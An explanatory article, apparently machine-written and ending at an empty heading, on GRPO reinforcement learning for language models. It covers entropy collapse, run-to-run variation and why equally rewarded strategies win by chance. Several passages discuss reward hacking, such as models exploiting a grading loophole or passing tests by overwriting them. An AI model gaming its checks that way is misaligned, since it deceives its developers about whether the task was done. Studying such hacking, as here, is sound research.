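# Entropy collapse and training instability as causes of different outcomes in language-model reinforcement learning

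## Reinforcement learning on language models, and how two runs can differ

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. The model produces an answer, a scoring rule grades it, and the training software adjusts the model so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. It writes by drawing tokens from those probabilities one at a time. Developers first train it to imitate large amounts of text. Many then apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

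A run is one such training process from beginning to end. Its recipe is everything the developer fixes in advance: the starting model, the prompts, the reward, and settings such as the learning rate, which scales each change to the model's weights. Two runs of the same recipe can still end differently. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on programming problems whose grading had a loophole, and recorded the first training step at which at least half of the answers exploited it. That step varied between runs of the same recipe. They attributed the variation to chance in the sampling of answers and in the updates that follow.

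### One training step

The usual algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model, to predict a response's expected reward. GRPO drops that network and instead compares several responses to the same prompt.

Each training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy (the model being trained) writes a group of responses, called rollouts. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 rollouts per question. *WinDOM* (Li Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which trained a small model to click on the right element of a screenshot, used eight. The rollouts differ because each token is a random draw. A checker then gives each rollout a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

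The software next converts rewards into advantages. An advantage measures how much better a rollout did than its group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes eight rollouts and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) uses this formula, which divides by the number of rollouts, here eight, to compute the standard deviation. Software that divides by seven instead gives advantages of +1.62 and −0.54.

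If only one of the eight rollouts were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so the update reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one. If all eight rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update, whether the answers were all right or all wrong. Li Chen and colleagues reduced this problem by giving partial reward for clicks near the target, so that rollouts rarely earn the same reward.

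Every token in a rollout inherits the rollout's advantage. For each token, the software then computes this term, in which A is that advantage:

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

It averages the terms over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts in the group and over the prompts, and the update changes the weights to increase the result. The importance ratio ρ is the probability of a token under the current weights divided by its probability under the weights that sampled it. If a token's probability was 0.30 when it was sampled and is now 0.36, its ratio is 1.2. Right after sampling, all ratios equal 1, and the update raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct rollouts and lowers the probability of those in the six wrong ones.

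Clipping limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, the value Li Chen and colleagues chose, the term for a token in a correct rollout stays at 1.2 × 1.73 ≈ 2.08 once its ratio passes 1.2, so raising the token's probability further gains nothing. A token in a wrong rollout stops contributing to the update once its ratio falls below 0.8. The minimum in the formula keeps clipping from blocking corrections. If a token in a wrong rollout has become 1.5 times as likely, its term is 1.5 × (−0.58) ≈ −0.87, unclipped, and the update can still lower its probability. *DeepSeekMath* made only one update per batch of rollouts, so in principle its ratios stayed at 1 and clipping had no effect. Clipping matters when the software makes several updates from the same rollouts, and the choice of bounds then affects how much variety the policy keeps.

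The last term, β times D_KL, charges the policy for drifting away from a reference model, usually the model that the run started from.

After the update, the changed policy generates the rollouts for the next step. A run therefore produces its own training data, and a chance difference at one step can change the data the model learns from at the next.

### Entropy, KL divergence and pass@k

Entropy measures how random a probability distribution is. For next-token probabilities p it is

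$$H = -\sum p \ln p$$

Suppose four tokens could come next. If each has probability 0.25, the entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. If one has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If one token is certain, it is zero. Policy entropy is the average of this entropy over the token positions in the rollouts. When it is very low, repeated attempts at the same prompt are nearly identical.

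Because entropy is measured token by token, it can be high when a model varies its wording but uses the same method each time. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that remedies aimed only at token-level entropy can succeed by that measure and still leave the policy concentrated on a few solutions.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

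$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum \pi \ln\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Suppose the reference model gives two tokens probability 0.5 each and the trained policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37. Swapping the two distributions gives 0.51, so the order matters. The GRPO objective puts the trained policy first.

*DeepSeekMath* estimates the divergence from the tokens that the policy actually sampled. If x is the reference model's probability for a token divided by the policy's, the token contributes x − ln x − 1, which is never negative. In the example, the common token contributes 0.14 and the rare one 2.39. The policy samples the common token 90% of the time and the rare one 10%, so the average is again 0.37. *DeepSeekMath* multiplied the penalty by β = 0.04. Many later implementations set β to zero, which removes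 the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025). Li Chen and colleagues also set it to zero.

Pass@k concerns results. It is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A policy that solves a problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Over a set of problems, the two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, if the starting model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@8 is 94%. If training then raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@8 falls to 50%. Lochab and colleagues report that RLVR frequently improves single attempts while reducing coverage in this way. A run with a higher pass@1 may therefore have lost the ability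 to find some answers.

### What varies between runs of one recipe

Much of the variation comes from random numbers that the software draws on purpose. A seed is the number that starts the random-number generator. In Li Chen and colleagues' setup, the seed determines which 8,000 prompts the run trains on, their order, and the random draws that produce the rollouts, which are the model's attempts at those prompts.

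Sampling alone can make two runs differ at the first step. If the starting policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains two correct ones on average, but about one group in ten contains none. A run that draws a group with none learns nothing from the problem at that step, while another run with the same starting weights may draw two correct rollouts, each with an advantage of +1.73.

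Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do the arithmetic, add unintended variation. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation in text generation to the way servers group requests. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and a different batch size can change the order of additions.

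The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B the same question about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the software set to take the most probable token every time. The responses included 80 distinct texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 responses gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab substituted routines that keep the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical.

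Lower precision makes such differences larger. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an example in which reordering a sum changes the answer in the 16-bit format BF16 but not in 32 bits. The same paper found that in models that reason at length, small rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought and change the accuracy. Results can also vary with hardware and its software. *AgriManager* (2026), which trains language models to manage simulated farms, reports that one saved model gave different results on 6 of 128 episodes when run on two machines with different drivers.

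Long runs also stop and restart, for instance when a shared cluster reclaims its machines. The run then resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. Li Chen and colleagues saved one every 100 steps, so they lost at most 100 steps of work to an interruption. When counting runs, *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026) treats all the resumed segments of a run as one lineage, because they continue the same weights and so are not independent repetitions.

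Fixing the seed does not guarantee an identical run. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a fixed seed fixes the random draws, but numerical reproducibility also requires GPU routines that always add in the same order and serving software whose results do not depend on the batch. In training, the order of addition can also vary during the backward pass, which works out the weight changes. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a common routine for this step adds numbers in whatever order the processor's cores finish.

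*AQLoRA* (2026) measured run-to-run variation in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from fixed examples. The standard deviation was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 across six runs with different seeds. There was no sign that fixing the seed reduced the spread, though the paper warns that with so few runs, a single result can reverse such a comparison. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites a stronger result by Summers and Dinneen, who found that changing one bit of a network's initial parameters leads to a very different final model. In reinforcement learning, small differences can also grow because a changed token can change a rollout, its reward and then the next update.

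How much chance affects the final result depends on the training recipe. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) reports that, at every learning rate where training failed, three seeds broke down at the same batch of rollouts. Chance was present in those runs too, but the settings determined the outcome.

Two papers that both report training with GRPO may have optimized different objectives, so it is also worth checking that their runs shared a recipe. *Rollout Cards* (2026) reports that TRL, a software library for this kind of training, has five incompatible variants of GRPO in a single configuration file. One option sets whether the importance ratio is computed for each token, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or once for the whole response.

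### Differences in score, in strategy and in survival

Runs can differ in score, which is the easiest difference to see and the one papers usually report. For example, Li Chen and colleagues found a range of 0.9 percentage points in scores on their held-out test across three seeds.

Two runs can also reach the same score by different strategies, where a strategy is a group of responses that solve or exploit a task in the same way. Lochab and colleagues show why the reward need not favor one correct strategy over another. The RLVR objective is the total probability that the policy places on responses the checker accepts. A policy that always gives one accepted solution scores the maximum of 1, and so does a policy that spreads its answers evenly over twenty. Once all the probability is on accepted responses, the objective has the same value however that probability is divided among them, so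 the strategy a run ends with depends on the course of training.

The argument applies to exploits as well as genuine solutions, because it depends only on what the checker accepts. A program that passes the tests by overwriting them gets the same reward as one that works. Two runs with equal training reward may therefore have learned very different things, and we can tell them apart only by inspecting the responses. To do this, Deng and colleagues sort rollouts into correct, hacking and other.

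Finally, one run may fail while another does not. In a training collapse, reward or accuracy drops suddenly and stays down. One known cause is a numerical mismatch between the software that samples rollouts and the software that trains on them. Entropy collapse is a different event, in which the policy's outputs become nearly identical, and its score may be high at the time. Some failures are less visible than a training collapse. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed training runs, mentions one in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

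Reward hacking means getting high reward without doing the intended task. A run may show little of it only because the model never became capable enough to find the loophole, so a failed run is easy to mistake for a well-behaved one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) raises this doubt about its own results. The study trained small agents, without a language model, in a simulated environment that permits reward hacking. Some runs showed no hacking, but they lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with roughly a million in the work it extends, and the agents had not learned the intended task either.

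The choice of measure can hide large differences between runs. Deng and colleagues mainly measure the step at which hacking reaches half of all rollouts, and they count a run that never reaches that level as having lasted to the end. Suppose two hypothetical runs never reach it and both finish with 5% of rollouts hacking, but the first has 70% correct and 25% failing, while the second has 5% correct and 90% failing. The two runs are equally safe by this measure, yet hacking accounts for 7% of the rewarded rollouts in the first and half in the second.

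## Why a policy's entropy falls during training

Unless the developer acts to prevent it, policy entropy usually drops quickly at the start of an RLVR run and then stays close to zero. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this drop in 11 base models, which have only learned to predict text. The models came from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math) and ranged from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The researchers trained them on mathematics and programming problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy, and the first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%.

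A policy learns only from the responses it samples, so an early fall in entropy can determine how a run turns out. If the policy uses an approach in 10% of its rollouts, a group of eight rollouts has a 57% chance of including that approach at least once. If the policy uses it in only 1%, the chance drops to 8%.

Entropy is a fair guide to how varied the responses are. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B under four settings that pushed entropy up or down. The average rank correlation between entropy and the share of distinct word sequences in the model's answers was 0.88, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together and 0 means they are unrelated. This share measures variety of wording, not of strategy.

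### A fitted law and its ceiling

Cui and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out problems tracked entropy along a simple curve:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each combination of model and training data. With hypothetical values of a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, accuracy is 0.16 at an entropy of 1, 0.37 at 0.5, and 0.50 at zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so the highest accuracy the formula allows is b − a, which is 0.50 in this example.

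The researchers also used the curve to forecast accuracy. For the Qwen2.5 models, they fitted it to the first 36 training steps and predicted the next 200, with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve's constants barely changed when they replaced GRPO with RLOO or PRIME, but they did change with the training data and varied smoothly with model size. If the model and the data determine the constants, two runs of the same recipe should approach about the same accuracy. They could still reach it by different strategies, because the curve predicts only accuracy.

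A close fit does not show that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Both quantities change fast and then level off, and a smooth curve with two constants can fit many pairs of quantities that do this. Cui and colleagues doubt that the law is universal, since other researchers saw different entropy patterns with other models or with training data that the policy did not generate.

Jin and colleagues found a counterexample by adding an entropy bonus to the objective and adjusting its size during training, which kept entropy near its starting value of 0.37. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and passed that of the ordinary run. The rank correlation between entropy and accuracy also varied by test. It was −0.89 on a programming benchmark and +0.63 on an instruction-following benchmark. The ceiling therefore seems to apply to runs that don't control entropy.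 Cui and colleagues also don't regard it as an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning.

### How one update changes entropy

The direction in which an update moves entropy depends on which tokens it favors. A language model first gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities with the softmax function:

$$p_a = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}}$$

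Suppose an update changes each logit by a small amount δz. Ignoring terms in the square of that amount, the probability of token a changes by

$$\delta p_a = p_a\Big(\delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\delta z_b\Big)$$

A token therefore gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average. Differentiating the entropy H = −Σ p ln p gives

$$\delta H = -\sum_a (\ln p_a + 1)\,\delta p_a = -\sum_a \ln p_a\,\delta p_a$$

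The 1 drops out because the changes in probability sum to zero. Substituting the expression for δp gives

$$\delta H = -\sum_a p_a \ln p_a\Big(\delta z_a - \sum_b p_b\,\delta z_b\Big) = -\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ \delta z)$$

Entropy falls when the covariance between a token's log-probability and the change in its logit is positive, meaning that the two tend to be above their averages together. This happens when an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that were already likely.

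The training algorithm determines δz. Natural policy gradient limits each step by how far it moves the output probabilities, not by how far it moves the weights. In the simplest case it changes each logit by the learning rate η times the token's advantage A, so

$$\delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ A)$$

Ordinary policy gradient changes each logit by ηpA on average. The extra factor p appears because the policy samples likely tokens more often, and so updates them more often. The result is

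$$\delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(\ln p,\ pA)$$

Cui and colleagues give both formulas and credit the natural-gradient version to a 2025 blog post by Jiacai Liu. Developers rarely use natural policy gradient on language models because it takes a lot of computation.

Consider a policy that gives a common answer with probability 0.6, a middling one with 0.3 and a rare one with 0.1. Its entropy is 0.898. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the advantage is the reward minus its average. (GRPO would also divide by the standard deviation, which changes the size of the covariance but not its sign.) If the common and middling answers are correct, the average reward is 0.9 and the advantages are +0.1, +0.1 and −0.9. They average zero over the policy's own probabilities, so the covariance is the average of ln p times A:

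$$0.6(-0.511)(0.1) + 0.3(-1.204)(0.1) + 0.1(-2.303)(-0.9) \approx +0.14$$

Entropy falls. If only the rare answer is correct, every advantage changes sign, the covariance is −0.14 and entropy rises.

| Correct answers | Advantages (common, middling, rare) | Cov(ln p, A) | Cov(ln p, pA) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common only | +0.4, −0.6, −0.6 | +0.23 | +0.081 | falls |
| Common and middling | +0.1, +0.1, −0.9 | +0.14 | +0.024 | falls |
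| Middling only | −0.3, +0.7, −0.3 | −0.09 | −0.057 | rises |
| Rare only | −0.1, −0.1, +0.9 | −0.14 | −0.024 | rises |

The approximation is good for small steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, one natural-gradient step lowers the entropy from 0.898 to 0.884 when the common and middling answers are correct, and raises it to 0.912 when only the rare answer is correct. The formula predicts a fall of 0.014 in the first case and a rise of 0.014 in the second. When the common and middling answers are both correct, ordinary policy gradient raises the common answer's logit twice as much as the middling one's, so the more common of two equally rewarded strategies has an advantage.

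Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that raising one token's logit lowers entropy if the token's probability is above e^(−H), where H is the current entropy, and raises entropy if it is below. The entropy in the example, 0.898, is the same as for a choice among e^0.898 ≈ 2.45 equally likely options, each with a probability of about 0.41. Only the common answer has a probability above 0.41, so rewarding either of the others raises entropy.

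In GRPO, an update on a sampled token also moves the logits of the tokens that the policy did not sample. Wang and colleagues account for this with a baseline. For a sampled token k, the change is

$$\delta H \approx -\alpha\Big(S_k - \sum_i p_i S_i\Big),\qquad S_i = p_i\,(H + \ln p_i)$$

where α is the learning rate times the importance ratio times the advantage. In the example, the term in brackets is +0.134 for the common answer, −0.190 for the middling one and −0.238 for the rare one. Penalizing a token reverses the effect, so a penalty on the common answer raises entropy and a penalty on the rare answer lowers it.

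These derivations rely on simplifying assumptions. Cui and colleagues treat each context as having its own separate logits and ignore how an update changes which contexts the policy visits. In a real network, all contexts share the same weights, so an update on one token also changes the probabilities of tokens in other contexts. Wang and colleagues argue that the single-token effects dominate at the small learning rates used in fine-tuning, but they describe a rigorous account of the shared weights as an open problem.

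### Why entropy falls although advantages average zero

The steady fall in entropy must come from a link between advantages and probability. If the two were unrelated, entropy would on average stay the same, because GRPO's advantages average zero within each group and the terms in brackets also cancel. In the example, the three bracketed values sum to zero when weighted by 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The link is that the policy tends to be more confident in its correct responses. If we treat each response as a single choice, the covariance within a GRPO group takes a simple form. With q as the share of correct rollouts, it is

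$$\sqrt{q(1-q)}\;\big(\overline{\ln p}_{\text{correct}} - \overline{\ln p}_{\text{wrong}}\big)$$

Suppose six of eight rollouts are correct. The correct ones have an average log-probability per token of −0.3, and the two wrong ones have an average of −0.5. The covariance is 0.433 × 0.2 ≈ +0.087, and entropy falls. If the policy were equally confident in both kinds of response, the covariance would be zero.

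In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that responses with positive advantages had a higher average log-probability than those with negative advantages throughout a training run of Qwen3-4B-Base. Rewarding confident correct answers therefore reduced entropy more than penalizing less confident wrong ones increased it.

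They also prove a related result that doesn't assume separate logits for each context. Rewarding a token lowers entropy if the token's probability exceeds a baseline set by the tokens that lose probability to it, so entropy falls when probability moves from less likely tokens to more likely ones. Nobody can compute the baseline exactly in advance because it depends on how the update changes the other tokens. In their measurements, the average response was well above the baseline whether they trained on correct responses, wrong responses or both.

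Other measurements fit this account. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance was larger on easy prompts, where the model's most likely answer is usually right, and smaller on hard ones. It was highest early in training, then settled at a lower but positive level. Jin and colleagues found that GRPO raised the probability of both correct and wrong responses and narrowed the gap between them. A narrower gap means a smaller covariance, which would help explain why entropy falls more slowly later in a run.

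The fall in entropy reinforces itself. Once the policy becomes slightly more confident in a few correct solutions, it samples them more often, and training on each sample makes them more likely still. Li and colleagues add that as rewards rise over a long training run, fewer responses have negative advantages, so fewer updates push entropy back up.

A small number of tokens account for much of the fall in entropy. Cui and colleagues found that in the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. Their methods, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, restrain updates on these high-covariance tokens.

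### How well the theory predicts measured entropy

Researchers disagree about how closely the covariance follows the loss of entropy in practice. Cui and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, making one update per batch of rollouts. They computed the covariance between responses to the same prompt, averaged it over the batch, and plotted it beside the entropy lost at each step. The two curves had similar shapes, which they regard as strong support for the theory. But any two curves that start high and then level off will look alike over a whole run, even if the covariance at a given step poorly predicts the entropy lost at that step.

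Jin and colleagues found only a weak step-by-step relation between the covariance and the change in entropy. They reran GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B in five settings and recorded both versions of the covariance along with the entropy change. The rank correlations were generally small, even in the setting with one update per batch, which is closest to the theory.

Jin and colleagues' explanation concerns the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The derivation assumes stochastic gradient descent, which moves each weight in proportion to its current gradient. Language-model training normally uses AdamW, which sets each step using running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. Each step therefore depends partly on earlier batches, and the changes in the logits are no longer proportional to the current advantages. The explanation is plausible, but they offer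 it only as a hypothesis.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, blame how the covariance is estimated. In the derivation, the covariance is taken over alternative tokens in one context. But training usually samples only one token per context, so the token-level estimate by Cui and colleagues compares each token with the average of the whole batch. Hao and colleagues object that this treats entropy as uniform across the prompts in a batch.

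For example, if a token has probability 0.5 and one other token has the remaining 0.5, entropy is already at its maximum for two options, so a small reward for either token leaves it almost unchanged. If the other 0.5 is instead spread evenly over 50 tokens, the entropy H is 2.65, and rewarding the first token lowers it because the token's probability is above the threshold e^(−H), which is about 0.07. An estimate based on the batch average gives the same value in both cases, because the token's probability and advantage are the same.

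Hao and colleagues replaced the batch average with the entropy of each token's own context. They compared both estimates with measured changes in entropy during standard GRPO training of three models. The rank correlations were 0.04, 0.08 and 0.06 for the covariance estimate, and 0.65, 0.72 and 0.61 for their own formula. Standard GRPO training normally uses AdamW, so the optimizer probably does not explain all of the weakness that Jin and colleagues found. The new formula is still far from exact. Its linear correlation with the measured changes was about 0.4, so it explained less than a fifth of their variation.

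The evidence on direction is much stronger because it comes from experiments that intervened in training. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, and selected tokens by the sign of S, which is positive when a token's probability exceeds e^(−H). In rewarded responses, entropy fell when they kept only the updates on tokens with positive S and rose when they kept only those on tokens with negative S. Both effects reversed in penalized responses, as the theory predicts.

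Jin and colleagues ran a coarser test that selected tokens by advantage alone. Training only on tokens with zero or positive advantages led to a final entropy of 0.015, compared with 0.88 when training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages. Hao and colleagues likewise found lower entropy when training on correct responses than when training on wrong ones.

The theory is therefore useful for identifying which updates lower entropy, but poor for predicting how much entropy a given step will lose. It can explain why runs of the same recipe usually become less random, though researchers can't yet use it to predict which of two such runs will lose its variety first.

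### Settings that change the speed of the fall

Jin and colleagues identified three parts of the training setup that affect entropy: the number of updates per batch of rollouts, the clipping bounds and the diversity of the training prompts. They varied each while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems.

When the software makes several updates from one batch, only the first uses rollouts from the current policy. The later updates are off-policy because their rollouts come from slightly older weights. With the usual clipping bounds of 0.8 and 1.2, final entropy was 0.118 with one update per batch, 0.023 with two and 0.018 with four. Average accuracy on the mathematics tests rose from 44.1% to 45.0%, while pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%.

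More updates can raise entropy as well as lower it. With an upper clipping bound of 1.28, entropy rose during training, and additional updates made it rise faster. The number of updates seems to amplify whichever trend the other settings produce.

The clipping bounds had the largest effect. With four updates per batch, raising the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 raised final entropy from 0.018 to 0.54. A higher upper bound lets rare tokens in correct rollouts gain more probability, which raises entropy according to the theory. Lowering the lower bound from 0.8 to 0.72 reduced final entropy slightly, to 0.016, because rare tokens in wrong rollouts could then lose more probability. Raising the lower bound to 0.88 gave a final entropy of 0.047, and removing clipping gave 0.067.

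To test the effect of prompt diversity, Jin and colleagues sorted the training prompts into 1,000 clusters of similar problems and compared subsets drawn from the largest clusters with random subsets of the same size. The clustered subsets gave lower final entropy at four of the five sizes, but most of the differences were small, such as 0.114 against 0.118 with about 10,000 prompts and 0.024 against 0.029 with 616. They report only one value for each subset, so chance could explain some of these gaps. Size had a clearer effect, since final entropy was 0.118 with the full set and 0.029 with 616 random prompts.

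The run on 616 clustered prompts still averaged 45.1% accuracy on the mathematics tests, compared with 44.1% for the run on the full set, but its pass@64 was lower, at 69.6% compared with 74.4%.

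## How chance decides between strategies that earn the same reward

As entropy falls, a policy concentrates on fewer strategies. When several strategies are correct, the reward does not determine which of them survive, so the final mix can depend partly on chance. Lochab and colleagues prove that the gradient of the expected reward is zero once a policy gives only accepted responses. The reward then provides no signal to restore a correct strategy that has disappeared or to remove one that remains.

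### The feedback cycle

Lochab and colleagues describe a four-step cycle through which a small imbalance between correct strategies can grow until one dominates. The first step is uneven sampling. If two correct strategies are equally likely and six of eight rollouts are correct, those six split evenly only 31% of the time, so in most groups one strategy appears more often than the other.

The update then favors the strategy that appeared more often. All correct rollouts in a group have the same advantage, here +0.58, so a strategy's total advantage is proportional to the number of its rollouts. If the six correct rollouts split four to two, the first strategy's total is 2.31 and the second's is 1.15. The update therefore widens the gap in probability, and the next group will probably contain even more rollouts that use the first strategy.

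Eventually the rarer strategy drops out of the samples. Training can reinforce a strategy only through groups that contain it, and a strategy that the policy uses 0.1% of the time appears in only about 0.8% of groups of eight samples, compared with 7.7% for one used 1% of the time.

The cycle occurs only when groups contain some wrong answers as well as correct ones. Lochab and colleagues prove that uneven counts are inevitable for a policy that gives only correct answers, but in that case GRPO's advantages are all zero, so the imbalance has no effect.

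They also describe the loss of a rare strategy as irreversible, arguing that its probability can only fall while the policy doesn't sample it, but it can sometimes rise. Suppose a policy gives one wrong answer with probability 0.6, a first correct strategy with 0.3 and a second with 0.1, and a group contains five wrong answers and three uses of the first strategy. The update takes more probability from the wrong answer than it gives to the first strategy, so the second becomes slightly more likely although it wasn't sampled. Its share of the correct answers still falls, because the first strategy gains much more. The policy can also sample a rare strategy again by chance, so recovery is unlikely but possible.

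### How the update rule affects the gap

The update rule determines whether the more probable of two correct strategies systematically gains on the other. Let Z be the total probability of correct answers and p₁ and p₂ the probabilities of the two strategies. With a reward of 1 or 0 and the average reward as the baseline, both strategies have an advantage of A = 1 − Z. As in the entropy formulas, the average change in a strategy's logit is ηpA under ordinary policy gradient, which is larger for the more probable strategy, and ηA under natural policy gradient, which is the same for both. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (Hwang and Hwang, 2026) sets out the same two rules for models that learn from agreement among their own answers.

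The logarithm of p₁/p₂ equals the difference between the two logits. Under ordinary policy gradient, its expected change is

$$\delta \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \eta\,(1-Z)\,(p_1-p_2)$$

This is positive whenever the first strategy is more likely, so the gap tends to grow. Lochab and colleagues derive the same result for GRPO, with the advantage of a correct rollout in place of 1 − Z and the group size as an extra factor. Under natural policy gradient, the expected change is

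$$\delta \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2} = \eta\,(1-Z)-\eta\,(1-Z) = 0$$

Natural policy gradient therefore changes the ratio between the two strategies only through sampling noise, which can be large. The sample estimate of the natural gradient divides each sampled strategy's update by that strategy's probability. A strategy with a probability of 1% appears a thirtieth as often as one at 30%, but gets an update 30 times as large each time it appears.

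Both changes shrink as Z approaches 1, because the advantages of correct answers approach zero. In the simplest case, with two correct strategies and one wrong answer, the equations for small steps of ordinary policy gradient have an exact solution. With r = p₁/p₂, the following quantity stays constant during training:

$$\frac{(r-1)^3\,(r+1)}{r^2}\cdot\frac{1-Z}{Z}$$

Suppose the policy starts with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 for the two correct strategies and 0.5 for the wrong answer. The more likely of the correct strategies then has 60% of their combined probability, and its share changes as follows.

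| Probability of a correct answer | Larger strategy's share, ordinary policy gradient | Larger strategy's share, natural policy gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 69% | 60% |
| 99% | 83% | 60% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 60% |

The larger strategy would take over completely only if training continued forever. If training stopped at 99% accuracy on this prompt, the model would still use the second strategy in about one answer in six.

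GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves along this path, but not the average path. Progress also slows as accuracy rises, because more groups contain no wrong answers. At 90% accuracy, 43% of groups of eight are entirely correct and produce no update, and at 99% accuracy, 92% are. The policy can therefore stop changing before it has fully locked in to one strategy.

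Like the entropy formulas, these calculations treat each prompt separately and leave out the optimizer. In a language model, updates from other prompts can still shift the balance between strategies after one prompt stops contributing updates.

### When luck matters

Lochab and colleagues tested the cycle in an artificial environment small enough to record every probability. Their policy chose among 20 outputs, three of which were correct. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps from three starting points, with five seeds for each.

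When the three correct outputs started out equally likely, the policy concentrated on one of them in every run, but not always the same one. It concentrated on one output in three runs and on each of the others in one run. When the starting probabilities were in the ratio 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 or 4 : 2 : 1, the policy concentrated on the initially most likely output in all five runs at each ratio.

The runs with unequal starts did not lock in completely. After the mild imbalance, entropy among the correct outputs ended at 32% of its maximum, which corresponds to a leading output with roughly 90% of the probability on correct outputs. After the strong imbalance, entropy ended at 16% of its maximum, which corresponds to a share of about 96%.

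Chance matters most when two strategies start with nearly equal probabilities. Suppose a policy uses one correct strategy 21% of the time and another 19%. In a group of eight rollouts, the first strategy appears on average in 0.16 more rollouts than the second, but the standard deviation of this difference is 1.8. Over many groups, the average difference adds up in proportion to the number of groups, while the standard deviation grows with its square root. If the probabilities barely changed, it would take about 125 groups for the two to be equal. With strategies at 30% and 10%, one group would be almost enough.

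Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leaves the systematic drift unchanged but reduces the accumulated noise by a factor of about 1.4. Larger groups also reduce the noise.

Two runs from the same model start with identical probabilities, so the cycle should usually lead both to the same strategy if one strategy starts out clearly more probable than the others. The runs are more likely to end up with different strategies if the starting probabilities are nearly equal. Both predictions are inferences from the equations and a very small experiment. Lochab and colleagues note that the mechanism is hard to observe directly in a large language model because nobody can list all the possible responses.

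The same reasoning applies to an exploit that the checker always accepts. If the policy solves a problem honestly 30% of the time and uses the exploit 1% of the time, the feedback favors the honest solution. On a problem that the model almost never solves, the exploit may be more common than the honest solution from the start.

### Urns and genetic drift

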